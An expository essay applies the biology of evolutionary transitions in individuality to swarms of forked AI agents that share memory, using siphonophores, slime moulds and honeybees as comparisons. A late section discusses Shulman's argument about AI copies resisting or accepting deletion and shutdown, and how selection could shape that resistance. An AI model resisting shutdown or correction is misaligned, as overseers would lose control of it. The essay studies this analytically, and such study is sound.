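# When a swarm of AI agents with a shared memory would count as one evolutionary individual

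## What a transition in individuality is, and what a shared-memory agent collective is

An evolutionary transition in individuality, or "transition" for short, is the process by which units that once reproduced separately become parts of a larger unit that reproduces and evolves as a whole. Animal cells, for example, descend from single-celled ancestors that lived and divided on their own, but now live and die as parts of a body. Biologists developed the theory of transitions for genes, cells and insects, but a swarm of AI agents that run on one model and share a memory looks similar enough that we can ask when it would count as one evolutionary individual, with the agents as its parts.

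By late 2026 the question applies to real systems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a group of about 10,000 agents that ran at the same time on one unreleased model and solved a roughly 90-year-old problem about the equations of fluid flow. The proof came about 88 hours after the first agents started, and the agents working on the problem sent 2.7 million messages. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* gives the same group size and adds that the company's mathematicians directed the agents. On a smaller scale, AI companies now sell shared memory stores that many agents can read and write.

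Observers have compared groups of AI agents to biological systems. In an opinion piece, *AI Colonies Are Coming*, Giansiracusa (2026) argued that the frontier of AI lies in what a colony of models can accomplish together. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study in which language-model agents form communities and leave written rules behind them, compares the outcome to the major transitions in evolution because both involve shared memory and division of labour. Whether the similarity extends beyond these two features depends on what biologists require of a transition, and their account starts with what natural selection requires.

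### What natural selection requires

The geneticist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. These variants survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations, so that fitness is heritable.

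A population evolves as long as its members vary, pass on their differences to offspring, and leave unequal numbers of offspring because of those differences. A set of things that meets these three conditions is a Darwinian population. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) called Lewontin's summary of the conditions perhaps the most commonly cited of its kind and offered two refined versions. Lewontin's 1970 wording is enough for a first sorting of cases.

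Lewontin reports a test-tube experiment that shows these conditions at work. Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues let molecules of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, copy themselves in a mixture of building blocks and a copying enzyme. Copying errors produced a mutant that resisted an inhibitor. With the inhibitor present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1 minutes. If supplies lasted an hour, the mutant would double 30 times and the original between 14 and 15 times, so the ratio of mutant to original would grow more than 40,000-fold. Without the inhibitor, both types doubled every minute, so the second condition failed and neither type gained on the other.

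Lewontin's three conditions don't specify a mechanism of heredity, and he expressly allowed for cultural inheritance. They therefore don't automatically rule out a text file that one agent passes to its copies, though whether the theory suits designed things at all is a separate question. The conditions don't require scarcity, since two bacterial strains with surplus food still undergo selection if one divides faster. They also don't fix the size of the unit, so they can describe selection among populations as well as among individuals.

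One Darwinian population can therefore exist inside another, and selection in the two can act in opposite directions. Lewontin's example is a mutant of the mould *Aspergillus*. Inside the mould's cells, a mutant particle multiplies at the expense of the normal one, but a mould left with only mutant particles dies. Selection among the particles therefore favours the mutant, while selection among moulds favours the normal type. Both kinds of selection operate in any collective whose members can reproduce. Within-collective selection is the change that occurs when some members out-reproduce others in the same collective, and between-collective selection is the change that occurs when some collectives out-reproduce others.

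### How groups became individuals

A transition shifts the balance between these two forces. West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, define the result by two conditions. Units that could once replicate independently can now replicate only as part of the larger unit, and the group has so little internal conflict that it behaves as a single fitness-maximizing individual. Koonin (2026), in *The first major transition*, writes that most selection pressure moves to the collective, but weaker selection among the parts continues. Cancer develops when a body loses control of selection among its cells.

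*Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* lists four canonical cases of transitions in individuality, which recur in the literature. Separate genes joined into chromosomes. Simple microbes combined into the complex cells of animals, plants and fungi, most likely when a bacterium came to live inside a host from the archaea, a major branch of microbes. Single cells gave rise to many-celled organisms. Solitary insects gave rise to colonies, such as those of the honeybee, in which workers raise a queen's offspring.

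*Translating Research on Evolutionary Transitions Into the Teaching of Hierarchical Complexity* (La, Grochau‐Wright and colleagues, 2025) traces the start of this line of research to Leo Buss's *The Evolution of Individuality* (1987) and an early paper by John Maynard Smith. Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry then gave it its best-known form in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). Their list of eight transitions is wider than the four cases above because it includes changes in how living things store and transmit information, such as the origins of the genetic code and language, neither of which created a new kind of individual. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* recounts later criticism that the list lacked unity and that its last item, the step from primate to human societies, did not involve free-living units merging into a higher-level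 individual.

That criticism applies to the comparison in *TerraLingua*, which names human societies alongside multicellular life as examples of transitions. West and colleagues put humans among the groups that have not made a transition, because people can reproduce outside any particular society and conflict within societies is far from negligible. They do so even though human societies have shared memory, in libraries and laws, and division of labour, in specialised trades. By this standard, a common notebook and a list of job titles are little evidence that a swarm of agents has made a transition.

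In the classification by West and colleagues, social aphids and *Melipona* bees both fall just short of a transition in individuality. Aphid colonies have little internal conflict, but their members do not depend on one another to reproduce. *Melipona* bees do depend on one another, but too much conflict persists in their colonies. West and colleagues also distinguish two steps that loose comparisons conflate. First a cooperative group forms, which is common and well understood. Then, much more rarely, the group becomes an integrated whole. According to La and colleagues, a theory of this second step has to explain how heritable differences in fitness come to exist among groups, when at the start they existed only among the individuals inside them.

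### Relatives and strangers

David Queller distinguished two kinds of transition, according to *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*. Fraternal transitions unite relatives, such as the cells that form an animal or the insects that form a colony. Egalitarian transitions unite unlike partners, as in the origin of the complex cell. Wilmsen and Kost (2026), in *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, describe the two routes as "staying together" and "coming together". Cells that fail to separate after division stay together, while aphids and the *Buchnera* bacteria that live inside them came together from separate lineages.

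The two routes start with different problems. Relatives carry the same genes, so each gains something when the others reproduce, but at first they do much the same work, and division of labour has to evolve after the group has formed. Partners of different kinds bring different abilities from the beginning but lack a common interest in each other's reproduction.

How the group forms seems to matter a lot on the fraternal route. West and colleagues find that obligate multicellular life, in which the cells cannot go back to living alone, arose only where daughter cells stuck together after division, making the group a clone. Slime moulds form their bodies from cells that had been living separately. These cells are also close relatives, sometimes very close, but slime moulds are still multicellular for only part of their life cycle.

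Biologists disagree about how often the egalitarian route has succeeded, mostly because they define an individual differently. Koonin counts every mutually beneficial symbiosis, and so thinks egalitarian transitions are even more common than fraternal ones. West and colleagues exclude well-known partnerships, such as the one between squid and luminous bacteria, because each partner can live without the other.

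Copies of one AI model resemble the clonal form of a fraternal transition. A collective of models from several developers, each good at something the others could not do, would be closer to an egalitarian transition.

### Weights, instances and forks

A large language model is a program that produces text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and normally stay fixed afterwards. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) describes a single model as a static artefact with hardly any lifelike properties. The model does nothing until someone runs it, and each running copy is called an instance. An operator can run thousands of instances from the same weights.

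An instance's behavior also depends on its context, the text it is working from, including instructions, the conversation so far, and the results of any tools it has used. Two instances with identical weights behave differently when their contexts differ. An agent is an instance that can do more than answer a question. It can act over many steps, for example by running code or editing files.

Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes an agent service in which each session starts with a fresh context by default, and whatever state the agent built up disappears when the session ends. To preserve information between sessions, the service offers stores of text documents that appear to the agent as an ordinary folder, so an agent can read what another agent wrote in an earlier session. A session can use up to eight stores, and each store holds up to 10,000 memories.

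A fork is a running copy of an agent that starts with the original's weights and its memory at the moment of copying. Forking is now routine. Anthropic's *Week 33 · August 10–14, 2026* (2026) announced that the company's programming tool, Claude Code, would have forking on by default in interactive sessions, so that the model can give a side task to a copy that has the whole conversation. Qwen's *Fork Subagent Design* describes a similar feature from a Chinese developer, in which the copy receives the parent's conversation history, standing instructions and tool definitions.

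Forking resembles cell division, with the weights in place of the genome and the memory in place of everything else a daughter cell receives. But an operator can replace the weights of every agent at once, while no animal replaces the genome in all its living cells partway through life. OpenAI did this during the mathematical work of September 2026, when it moved its running agents to a further trained version of the model that had become available. The results the agents had accumulated under the old weights carried over.

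The boundary of a candidate individual is also less obvious here than with a cell. Najarro and colleagues point out that it may be spread across weights, persistent memory and tools. They compare agents to the cells of a multicellular organism, whose inner workings an observer can ignore when studying the whole. Their comparison concerns how to describe a group, and a group can fit that description without ever reproducing.

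### Three arrangements of memory

Here, a collective is a group of agents that may count as a higher-level individual, and its members are those agents. Designers can connect the members' memories in at least three ways, and the choice affects how different the members can become.

In the simplest arrangement, which is shared memory in the full sense, all members read and write one store. Some systems let only some members write. Anthropic keeps such a store synchronised across all the sessions that use it. Because two agents may try to change the same note at once, the service allows a conditional update, which succeeds only if the note still matches what the writer last read. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives the example of an organisation-wide store that agents can only read, alongside stores for single users that agents can read and write. *Governed Shared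 Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists the problems that arise when a fleet of agents depends on common memory: who may retrieve which entry, which entry prevails when two agents disagree, who wrote what, and how to withdraw an outdated entry. Engineers treat these as matters of correctness, but in biological terms, how a system handles them determines which members can change what all the others, and all later members, inherit.

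In another arrangement, the new agent gets a copy of the memory at the fork, and the two copies then diverge. Anthropic's *Work with sessions* explains that a forked session starts with the original's history and leaves the original unchanged. The fork splits only the conversation, so both agents may still work in the same folder and see each other's edits to the files there. For this reason, many real systems combine private memories with shared files.

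In the remaining arrangement, agents keep private memories that are merged at intervals. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a process that builds a new memory store from one existing store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions. It merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries with the latest value and adds patterns found across the sessions. The old store remains unchanged, and the operator can discard the new one. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, the merged memory can record recurring mistakes and habits that no single agent could have noticed. OpenAI did something similar with groups of mathematical agents. After the groups had explored different approaches for a while, the company used its coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful insights from each group and fed them back as new prompts.

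### Ten collectives of one hundred forks

In a hypothetical example, an operator runs ten collectives, each consisting of 100 forks of one model. The agents in a collective share one notebook that they can all read and write. The ten notebooks are not connected.

Suppose each agent writes five notes a day. A notebook then gains 500 notes daily, all open to every member, and would reach a limit of 10,000 in 20 days unless someone pruned it. If each agent had a private memory instead, any two forks would differ by ten notes after the first day (five unique to each) and by 70 after a week. A weekly merge would bring the difference back to zero. The running example uses a common notebook, so members of one collective have the same weights and notes and differ only in their current contexts, while separate collectives have different notebooks.

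The operator can copy either a single agent or a whole collective. To copy an agent, the operator starts a new fork with that agent's current context and places it in a collective, where it uses that collective's notebook. To copy a collective, the operator duplicates the notebook and forks all 100 members, and the two notebooks then fill up separately. The operator can also switch off agents or collectives to keep the totals constant.

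| What the operator does | Effect among the members of one collective | Effect among the ten collectives |
|---|---|---|
| Copies one agent ten times and switches off ten others in the same collective | The agent's line grows from 1 in 100 to 11 in 100 | None: there are still ten, each with its own notebook |
| Copies one collective and switches off another | None: no member gains on its neighbours | The collective's line grows from 1 in 10 to 2 in 10 |

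The agents and the collectives can therefore each form a Darwinian population whether or not the other does. For example, the 1,000 agents may compete while the collectives never reproduce, or the collectives may multiply while no agent gains an advantage over its neighbours. Judging whether one of these collectives has become an individual requires four tests.

1. Collective reproduction: do whole collectives give rise to new ones that resemble them, and do some leave more than others because of their traits?
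2. Suppressed competition: has selection among the members of a collective become weak compared with selection among collectives?
3. Division of labour: do some members found the next generation while others only work and leave no descendants?
4. Dependence: have members lost the ability to function and reproduce outside the collective?

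## Choosing a definition of the individual, tested on colonial animals

Whether a swarm has become an individual depends partly on the definition of "individual", which biologists disagree about. *The Multiple Realizability of Biological Individuals*, by the philosopher Ellen Clarke, counts at least fifteen definitions in the literature.

The choice of definition changes what a biologist would record, as Clarke shows with aphids. Female aphids clone themselves all summer and reproduce sexually only once, at the end of the season. On one definition, an individual is everything that grows from a single fertilised egg, so all the summer's clones from one egg are one individual, even when scattered over many plants. On another, a new individual begins at every bottleneck, a stage when the life cycle passes through only one or a few cells, so each insect is a separate individual.

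Suppose that every insect in a clone carries gene variant A1 in spring, and that a fitter variant, A2, then spreads until 80% carry it. Someone who counts the whole clone as one individual would miss this natural selection among the insects, and would expect next year's clones to carry mostly A1, even though 80% of the insects that will produce them carry A2. An observer who treated a swarm of agents as one individual while its members were competing would make the same mistake.

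### Four definitions

Four definitions are especially useful for judging whether a swarm is one individual. They differ mainly in how much weight they give to the parts working together versus reproducing together.

West and colleagues count a group as an individual only if its members depend on the group to reproduce and have almost no conflict. Dependence here means needing the other members of a stated group. A male lion needs a lioness to mate with and zebras to eat, but the test is whether his cells can reproduce apart from one another. Similarly, an agent's need for electricity and computer chips is not evidence that it belongs to a larger individual.

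Conflict can also differ from trait to trait. In the ant *Formica exsecta*, a colony acts as a unit when it forages or clears refuse, but the queen and the workers have opposing interests over how many males and females to raise. West and colleagues therefore expect the boundary between groups and individuals to be blurry. They also deny that self-sacrifice is enough to make a group an individual, since some bacteria burst, and so die, to release substances that reduce competition, yet a group of them is not an individual.

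Queller and Strassmann (2009), in *Beyond society*, propose a definition with fewer requirements, in which the defining trait of an organism is near-unanimous cooperation among its parts, with almost no conflict. *Contextual organismality* describes their method as plotting each group on a graph of cooperation against conflict, so being an organism is a matter of degree.

The abstract of *Beyond society* lists common marks of an organism that the definition leaves out:

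- physical attachment and indivisibility
- clonality or high relatedness
- development from a single cell
- joint transmission of the parts' genes
- separation of reproductive cells from body cells
- membership in one species

*Some theoretical insights into the hologenome theory of evolution* concludes that this concept of the organism does not depend on how the parts are inherited, so a group could recruit new parts in every generation and still qualify. Queller had applied the same reasoning to insect colonies in a book review, which the blog post *David Queller on individuality* quotes. He argued that if some colonies show all cooperation and no conflict, consistency requires calling them organisms, and that the lack of a physical connection between the insects is "immaterial".

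*A levels-of-selection approach to evolutionary individuality* (Clarke 2016) starts from natural selection instead. Because a transition shifts selection from the members to the collectives, one could measure individuality as the share of all selection that acts between collectives, on a scale from 0 to 1. Clarke accepts this share as useful evidence but not as the definition, because it would make individuality depend on luck and population size. If every collective happened to leave the same number of offspring in one generation, there would be no selection between them, and they would all stop being individuals until the next generation.

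An alternative is to look for the products of past selection, such as complex adaptations. These help explain how a collective came about, but a collective that evolved as a unit in the past may no longer do so. Clarke therefore defines an evolutionary individual as a collection of living parts with mechanisms that give it the capacity to respond to selection between collections. She calls these individuating mechanisms. Some limit selection among the parts, as a bottleneck does by removing most of the genetic variation they could otherwise carry. Others increase the heritable differences among collections, as sexual reproduction does by producing new combinations of genes.

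A thought experiment shows why Clarke requires a mechanism. Tall giraffes reach more leaves than short ones and have more offspring. Suppose a biologist sorts a well-mixed population, on paper, into a tall group and a short group. All the variation in height now lies between the groups, so a standard calculation assigns all the selection to them and scores each group as a perfect individual. But the grouping has no effect on the giraffes, and selection is still acting on them rather than on the groups. An operator who sorted agents into "successful" and "unsuccessful" teams after the fact could produce the same false result.

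Wilmsen and Kost separate two components of individuality that the other definitions combine in different ways. A living thing has the physiological component if it is an integrated system with a boundary and can feed, regulate and maintain itself. It has the evolutionary component if it can take part in natural selection as a whole. Wilmsen and Kost sort living things into six types, based on whether they have each component and whether their parts share that component.

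| Type | Physiological component | Evolutionary component | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Present | Absent | Mule |
| II | Absent | Present | Virus |
| III | Present | Present | Free-living bacterium |
| IV | Each member has its own | Each member has its own | Squid with its luminous bacteria |
| V | Members share one | Each member keeps its own | Slug of the slime mould *Dictyostelium* |
| VI | Members share one | Members share one | Honeybee colony |

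Type VI marks a completed transition. A group's type can also change with its surroundings. For example, bacteria that can no longer make certain nutrients may cluster and supply one another, which makes the cluster type V. If those nutrients become plentiful, the cluster may break up into independently living cells, each type III.

### Siphonophores

Siphonophores are marine relatives of jellyfish and corals, and the best-known species is the Portuguese man o' war. Each siphonophore is a colony of connected units called zooids, and each zooid corresponds to a whole free-living animal in related species. *Improved phylogenetic resolution within Siphonophora (Cnidaria) with implications for trait evolution* (Munro, Siebert and colleagues, 2018) reports that some colonies grow more than 30 metres long.

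The colony starts as one embryo, which develops into the first zooid. One or two growth zones then appear and produce further zooids by budding, all genetically identical and still attached. *Stem cells in Nanomia bijuga (Siphonophora)* explains that animal colonies arise when asexual reproduction is not followed by physical separation. Siphonophores bud so regularly that their zooids form a repeating pattern along a stem, and each species has its own pattern.

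The zooids do different work. Swimming bells push the colony through the water but do not reproduce. Feeding zooids capture and digest prey, usually with a single tentacle each. Others produce eggs or sperm. Bracts, which are much-reduced zooids, protect their neighbours and help the colony float, and palpons help with digestion or defence in many species. According to Munro and colleagues, members of the genus *Forskalia* have at least five basic kinds of zooid.

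Genetically identical zooids can still specialise in this way. *Evolution of Gene Expression across Species and Specialized Zooids in Siphonophora* (Munro, Zapata and colleagues, 2022) compares gene activity in different kinds of zooid dissected from colonies. In the man o' war, one kind of zooid has a mouth but no tentacle, and another carries the tentacle. Biologists think that both evolved from a single ancestral feeding zooid. The paper reports 976 genes that were more active in the mature tentacle-bearing zooid and 606 that were more active in the mature feeding zooid. One genome can therefore support very different members, much as one set of model weights can support agents with different instructions.

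All the zooids share a single digestive cavity, and nerves coordinate them. *Structure and function of the nervous system in the stem* (Norekian and Meech, 2026) describes *Nanomia septata*, whose many swimming bells can drive the colony forwards or backwards to escape danger. Its stem has two giant nerve fibres, a nerve network throughout, and separate nerve tracts that link particular bells on opposite sides. The giant fibres carry excitation rapidly along the stem. Single bells can also contribute to slower swimming when the colony forages. *Phylogenetics of swimming behaviour in Medusozoa* cites bursts of up to 30 centimetres per second in another species, *Chelophyes appendiculata*, which has two bells and pulls in its stem as it flees.

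Some siphonophores are an exception to this unity. *Global Diversity and Review of Siphonophorae* (Mapstone, 2014) describes species in which a group of zooids at the end of the stem, called a eudoxid, matures, breaks off and lives freely. A eudoxid typically has a feeding zooid with its tentacle, a bract, and reproductive zooids that release eggs or sperm. On a strict reading of the dependence condition, a part that reproduces away from the colony counts against the colony being one individual. But the eudoxid has the same genes as the colony it left, and its offspring start new colonies from fertilised eggs. It is therefore better understood as the colony's means of reproducing than as a member that has left to compete with it.

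Nineteenth-century zoologists disagreed about whether a siphonophore was one animal or many. In 1851 the German zoologist Rudolf Leuckart argued that it was a colony of individuals that had divided the work among themselves. Thomas Huxley argued in 1852 that an individual is everything that develops from one fertilised egg, which makes the zooids organs of a single animal. Ernst Haeckel later tried to reconcile the two positions in his "Medusome Theory", which Mapstone dismisses as ill-founded.

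Part of the disagreement came from confusing what zooids do in the colony with where they came from. The 2022 gene study accepts that zooids are comparable to organs in function. The comparison fails for their origin, because an organ such as a liver never had free-living ancestors, whereas each zooid corresponds to an animal that did. Leuckart was right that the parts are descended from whole animals, and Huxley was right that they now belong to a single animal, which is the combination that a transition in individuality produces.

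Wilmsen and Kost describe the change within a single lifetime. A man o' war begins as one polyp, a type III unit, and buds off others that stay attached and specialise. By maturity none of the polyps can survive alone, and the colony is type VI.

### A slime mould and a beehive

The slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* also forms a body from many cells, but by gathering them. Its amoebae live and divide separately in the soil while food lasts. When they starve, they crawl together into a slug that moves as one body and then turns into a stalk topped with spores. The stalk cells die, and the spores disperse.

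Because the cells come from different places, a slug may contain unrelated strains, and a strain can gain by leaving others to build the stalk. Suppose two strains each contribute 50,000 cells to a slug, and the stalk needs 20,000. If each supplies half the stalk, each leaves 40,000 spores. If one strain supplies only 5,000 stalk cells and the other makes up the difference, the cheat leaves 45,000 of the 80,000 spores, raising its share from 50% to 56% in a single round. No strain can gain this way in a slug made of one clone, because every spore carries the same genes as the cells that died.

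West and colleagues reject *Dictyostelium* on both of their conditions. Conflict among the amoebae is strong enough to favour cheats, and the amoebae can go through many generations without forming a slug. Wilmsen and Kost class the slug as type V. It works as one integrated body, but its mixture of cells does not carry over to the next generation of slugs. The spores scatter, and the cells that hatch from them join whichever cells are nearby when food next runs out.

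The members of a honeybee colony are never attached to one another and are not clones, but West and colleagues still count the colony as a completed transition. Workers cannot found a colony, and a queen cannot raise her brood without workers. Workers also eat one another's eggs, so they gain little from laying any. Wilmsen and Kost class the colony as type VI and its members, considered separately, as incomplete. A worker maintains the colony but leaves no lineage, so she is type I. The queen and the males, called drones, reproduce but contribute little or nothing to the colony's upkeep, so they are type II.

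Insects with sterile workers reached this point without genetic identity. *Multicellularity in animals* reports that such colonies evolved only where a single female founded the colony after mating with one male for life. Under strict monogamy, an insect in most species is as closely related to a full sibling as to its own offspring, with a relatedness of one half in each case. An extra sibling then passes on as many of a worker's genes, on average, as an extra offspring would. In a clone the two values are also equal, but both are one. What aligns the members' interests is the equality between the two values, so the absolute level of similarity can be lower than in an animal's body. (Honeybee queens now mate with several males, but this habit evolved later.)

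The beehive is also a problem for any definition that requires a single connected body. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* adopts a definition in which an individual is "physically discrete", yet it lists the origin of insect colonies among the canonical transitions. Distance alone should not prevent agents on computers in different buildings from counting as one individual.

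An operator could assemble a swarm the way a siphonophore forms or the way a slime mould does. The 100 forks in the running example resemble zooids budded from one embryo. To follow the slime mould instead, the operator could connect 100 agents to a shared notebook after each had worked alone for a week. At five notes a day, each agent would bring 35 notes, so the notebook would start with 3,500 notes from 100 separate histories. A month later the two swarms might work equally well, and an observer could not tell them apart by watching them share notes.

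### The cases compared

The table below applies the four definitions to five biological cases and, provisionally, to the swarm from the running example. One case is the partnership between legumes, such as beans, and the bacteria in their roots, which supply the plant with nitrogen and get carbon in return. *Is evolution fundamental when it comes to defining biological ontology?* (Clarke 2020) discusses this partnership at length.

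| Case | West and colleagues | Queller and Strassmann | Clarke | Wilmsen and Kost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mature siphonophore colony | Individual | Organism | Individual to a high degree | Type VI |
| *Dictyostelium* slug | Not an individual: some conflict, and cells can live alone | Partly an organism: strong cooperation, some conflict | Individual to a low degree at most | Type V |
| Honeybee colony | Individual | Organism | Individual to a high degree | Type VI |
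| Mule | Its cells meet both conditions | Organism | Not an individual | Type I |
| Legume with root bacteria | Not an individual: some conflict, and the plant can live alone | Partly an organism | Not an individual | Type IV |
| Swarm of 100 forks with one notebook (provisional) | Not an individual: agents can still multiply separately | Possibly an organism | Undecided: depends on what limits copying | Type IV or V |

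West and colleagues themselves judge the slime mould, the honeybee and the legume. Wilmsen and Kost assign types to the man o' war, the slime mould, the honeybee and the mule, and Clarke judges the mule and the legume. The other entries come from applying each definition to the facts of the case.

The choice of definition hardly matters for the siphonophore and the honeybee, which qualify under all four, but it matters for the swarm. The swarm's agents share everything they write and may have no conflicting goals, which is close to the near-unanimous cooperation that Queller and Strassmann require. But the operator can copy any one agent into another collective, so the swarm fails the dependence condition used by West and colleagues. For Wilmsen and Kost, the swarm would resemble the squid and its luminous bacteria (type IV) if the agents could each do their work without the notebook, and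 the slug (type V) if they could not.

Two of these entries also rest on an assumption about machines. Clarke's definition refers to "living parts", and agents are not alive. Clarke also points out that biologists usually call a trait cooperative only if it evolved because it benefited another individual. Agents that share notes because an engineer told them to would not be cooperating in that sense. Whether design can substitute for evolution is a separate question from which definition to use.

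### Working as a unit and evolving as a unit

The mule, the legume and the aphid clone show that a thing can have one kind of unity without the other. A mule is an organism in the ordinary sense of the word, and it is as well integrated as a horse. It develops from a single cell, keeps its reproductive cells separate from the rest of its body and has a complex immune system. These mechanisms let other mammals evolve as individuals, but mules almost never have offspring, so natural selection cannot improve them by favouring some over others. For this reason, Clarke denies that a mule is an evolutionary individual, and Wilmsen and Kost give it only a physiological component.

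The legume and its bacteria lack evolutionary unity for a different reason, since both partners reproduce well. A single plant may host ten or more bacterial strains, and each partner does much better with the other than without. But the plant's seeds travel above ground while the bacteria spread through the soil, so a seedling usually picks up different strains from those its parent had. Even if a mutant plant and a mutant strain happen to suit each other exceptionally well, their offspring will rarely meet, so the combination is lost and the partners evolve individually rather than as a unit.

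Aphid clones have the opposite combination. All the insects in a clone come from one fertilised egg, but they share no gut or nerves, and each feeds for itself. The clone is not one evolutionary individual in Clarke's sense, because mutants can spread at the expense of other insects in it. Common origin is good evidence of evolutionary unity only when whole groups also reproduce and something limits competition inside them.

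A siphonophore's shared gut is evidence that its zooids work as a unit, and a swarm's shared memory is the same kind of evidence. Neither establishes that the group evolves as a unit. A siphonophore is an evolutionary individual because its zooids all descend from one egg and contribute to new colonies, each of which also starts from one egg. A swarm would need something comparable, such as a regular process by which a whole swarm produces another that inherits its shared memory and mix of roles.

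Wilmsen and Kost propose different tests for the two kinds of unity. To study physiological unity, a biologist can remove a partner or replace it with a similar one from elsewhere. If a host does equally well with a substitute bacterium, the original was not an integrated part of it. To study evolutionary unity, a biologist reconstructs the partners' family trees. If host and bacterium have always passed to the next generation together, the two trees will branch in the same order.

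Both methods also apply to the ten collectives of 100 forks. An engineer could swap the notebooks of two collectives and measure how much worse each one performs. A large drop would indicate that the agents and their notebook had become specialised to each other. The engineer could also draw one tree showing which notebook was copied from which, and another showing the ancestry of the agents. The trees will match if the operator always copies a notebook together with its 100 agents, but they will differ if agents often move between collectives, even when every collective works perfectly.

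### The definition behind the four tests

The four tests for a swarm follow Clarke's evolutionary definition and add the dependence condition from West and colleagues as the sign that a transition is complete. Collective reproduction and suppressed competition determine whether a swarm is an evolutionary individual, and to what degree. They correspond to the two jobs Clarke gives to individuating mechanisms: creating heritable differences among collectives and limiting selection inside each one. Dependence shows whether the swarm's members could go back to reproducing on their own. Division of labour is strong supporting evidence rather than a requirement, because West and colleagues treat traits such as sterility as neither necessary nor sufficient for a transition.

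This choice makes individuality a matter of degree. Some biologists emphasise the halfway point, where selection among collectives begins to outweigh selection among their members. Others recognise an individual only when nearly all selection acts on the collective. Clarke prefers a continuous scale but sees a use for both thresholds. The halfway point shows which kind of selection is stronger, while the stricter threshold is closer to what West and colleagues mean by negligible conflict.

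An evolutionary definition suits the swarm because it lets us predict which habits will spread. If selection acts mainly on whole collectives, habits that help the collective should spread even if they somewhat harm the agents that have them, whereas if it acts mainly on single agents, habits that get an agent copied should spread even when they harm the collective. We can't tell which will happen just from knowing that the agents work well together today.

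Clarke's version also allows for selection among the members of a clonal group. Some biologists rule this out because they reason that such a group has no genetic variation. Clarke replies that mutations soon make any large clone genetically varied, and that organisms can also inherit non-genetic differences, such as chemical marks on their DNA or different microbes. Similarly, identical weights alone do not satisfy the test of suppressed competition, because forks can acquire different memories and pass them on to their own forks.

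Queller and Strassmann could object that this definition gives heredity too much importance, since they count a group with full cooperation and no conflict as an organism, however its parts came together. Their concept may be better for judging whether a swarm acts as a unit, for example when deciding whether to deal with it as a single party. It is less useful for predicting how the swarm will change once some agents or collectives leave more copies than others.

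The philosopher Maureen O'Malley counts a legume and its bacteria as one individual because they collaborate to stay alive, and argues that an evolutionary account misses how the plant survives. On this metabolic view, a swarm and its notebook might also count as one individual. Clarke grants that metabolic individuals exist but doubts that the concept is useful enough to keep. Treating the plant and bacteria as separate individuals explains why the bacteria have not lost large parts of their genomes, as bacteria that pass directly from parent to offspring often do. The legume's bacteria spend part of their lives in the soil and compete for access to plants, which weeds out harmful mutations.

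*Contextual organismality* raises a different objection, which applies to all four definitions if they are used as fixed labels. Assigning a group to a category, or to one point on a graph, implies that the group won't change, but ecological conditions can strengthen or dissolve its unity. A swarm could change this way overnight. Collectives that evolve as units while the operator copies only whole collectives may stop doing so once the operator starts copying the most productive agents individually. A verdict on a swarm therefore has to state the period and copying rules it applies to.

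## Deciding whether evolutionary theory applies to designed agents

Unlike cells and insects, AI agents have designers, and an operator usually decides which of them to copy. Several authors have still applied the theory of transitions to AI, some to AI systems alone and others to humans and AI as a joint unit. A swarm of forks contains no humans, so conclusions about joint units may not apply to it.

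### Copies that accept deletion

An early argument concerns whole brain emulations, hypothetical software models of human brains that could do a person's work. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argued that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies, each ready to sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims.

Much of the advantage comes from deleting copies freely. People work better at some times than at others, so an owner could save an emulation at its best moment, run a fresh copy from that save for each short task, and then delete the copy. Shulman thought this might increase output several times over on tasks that take less than an hour. An owner could also train thousands of copies in different ways, copy the best to make the next generation, and delete the rest. Deleting copies after a limited time would also keep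 their values from drifting apart.

These methods work best with copies that do not try to escape. Some people believe that psychological continuity is what matters in survival, and for them being deleted and restarted from last night's copy might be no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might regard deletion as death but accept it for a cause, as a soldier does, if other copies will carry on their projects. Emulations would also have a reason to encourage this attitude in their copies, because if A cares equally about its future copies B and C, it will want them to care equally about each other.

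A competitive market would then spread the superorganisms. Suppose an ordinary emulation earns $1.00 per hour of computing, while a member of a superorganism earns $1.10 because it gets more done. The superorganism adds copies until demand for computers pushes the rent up to $1.10 an hour. An ordinary emulation can pay only 91% of that rent and has to stop running.

This step assumes that lineages pay for computing out of their own earnings and that no regulator limits copying. The operator usually pays for today's agents, so a productive lineage grows only if the operator chooses to expand it. Accepting deletion is also weaker evidence in an agent than in an emulation. An emulation would start with a human's fear of death, so its consent would show that its interests had changed, whereas an agent that doesn't resist shutdown may never have had an interest in continuing.

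But the argument does not depend on brains. Shulman's seminar abstract *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010) applied it to intelligent software in general. If operators keep whichever lineages resist deletion least, low resistance will spread among agents too.

### Humans and AI as a joint individual

Another line of work pairs AI with something that already reproduces. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, imagines a law that requires everyone to have an AI device and parents to copy the contents of their devices to new ones for their children. People already vary and have children who resemble them. Under this law, pairs of a person and a device would also vary and produce new pairs that resemble them.

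The law would be a scaffold, an outside condition that makes groups reproduce as units before they have their own mechanism for doing so. Something similar already happens when a child gets a parent's old phone with its apps and subscriptions. The devices depend on people from the start, and Rainey expects selection on pairs of people and devices to make the people depend on the devices too. Eventually the pairs might reproduce as units without the law.

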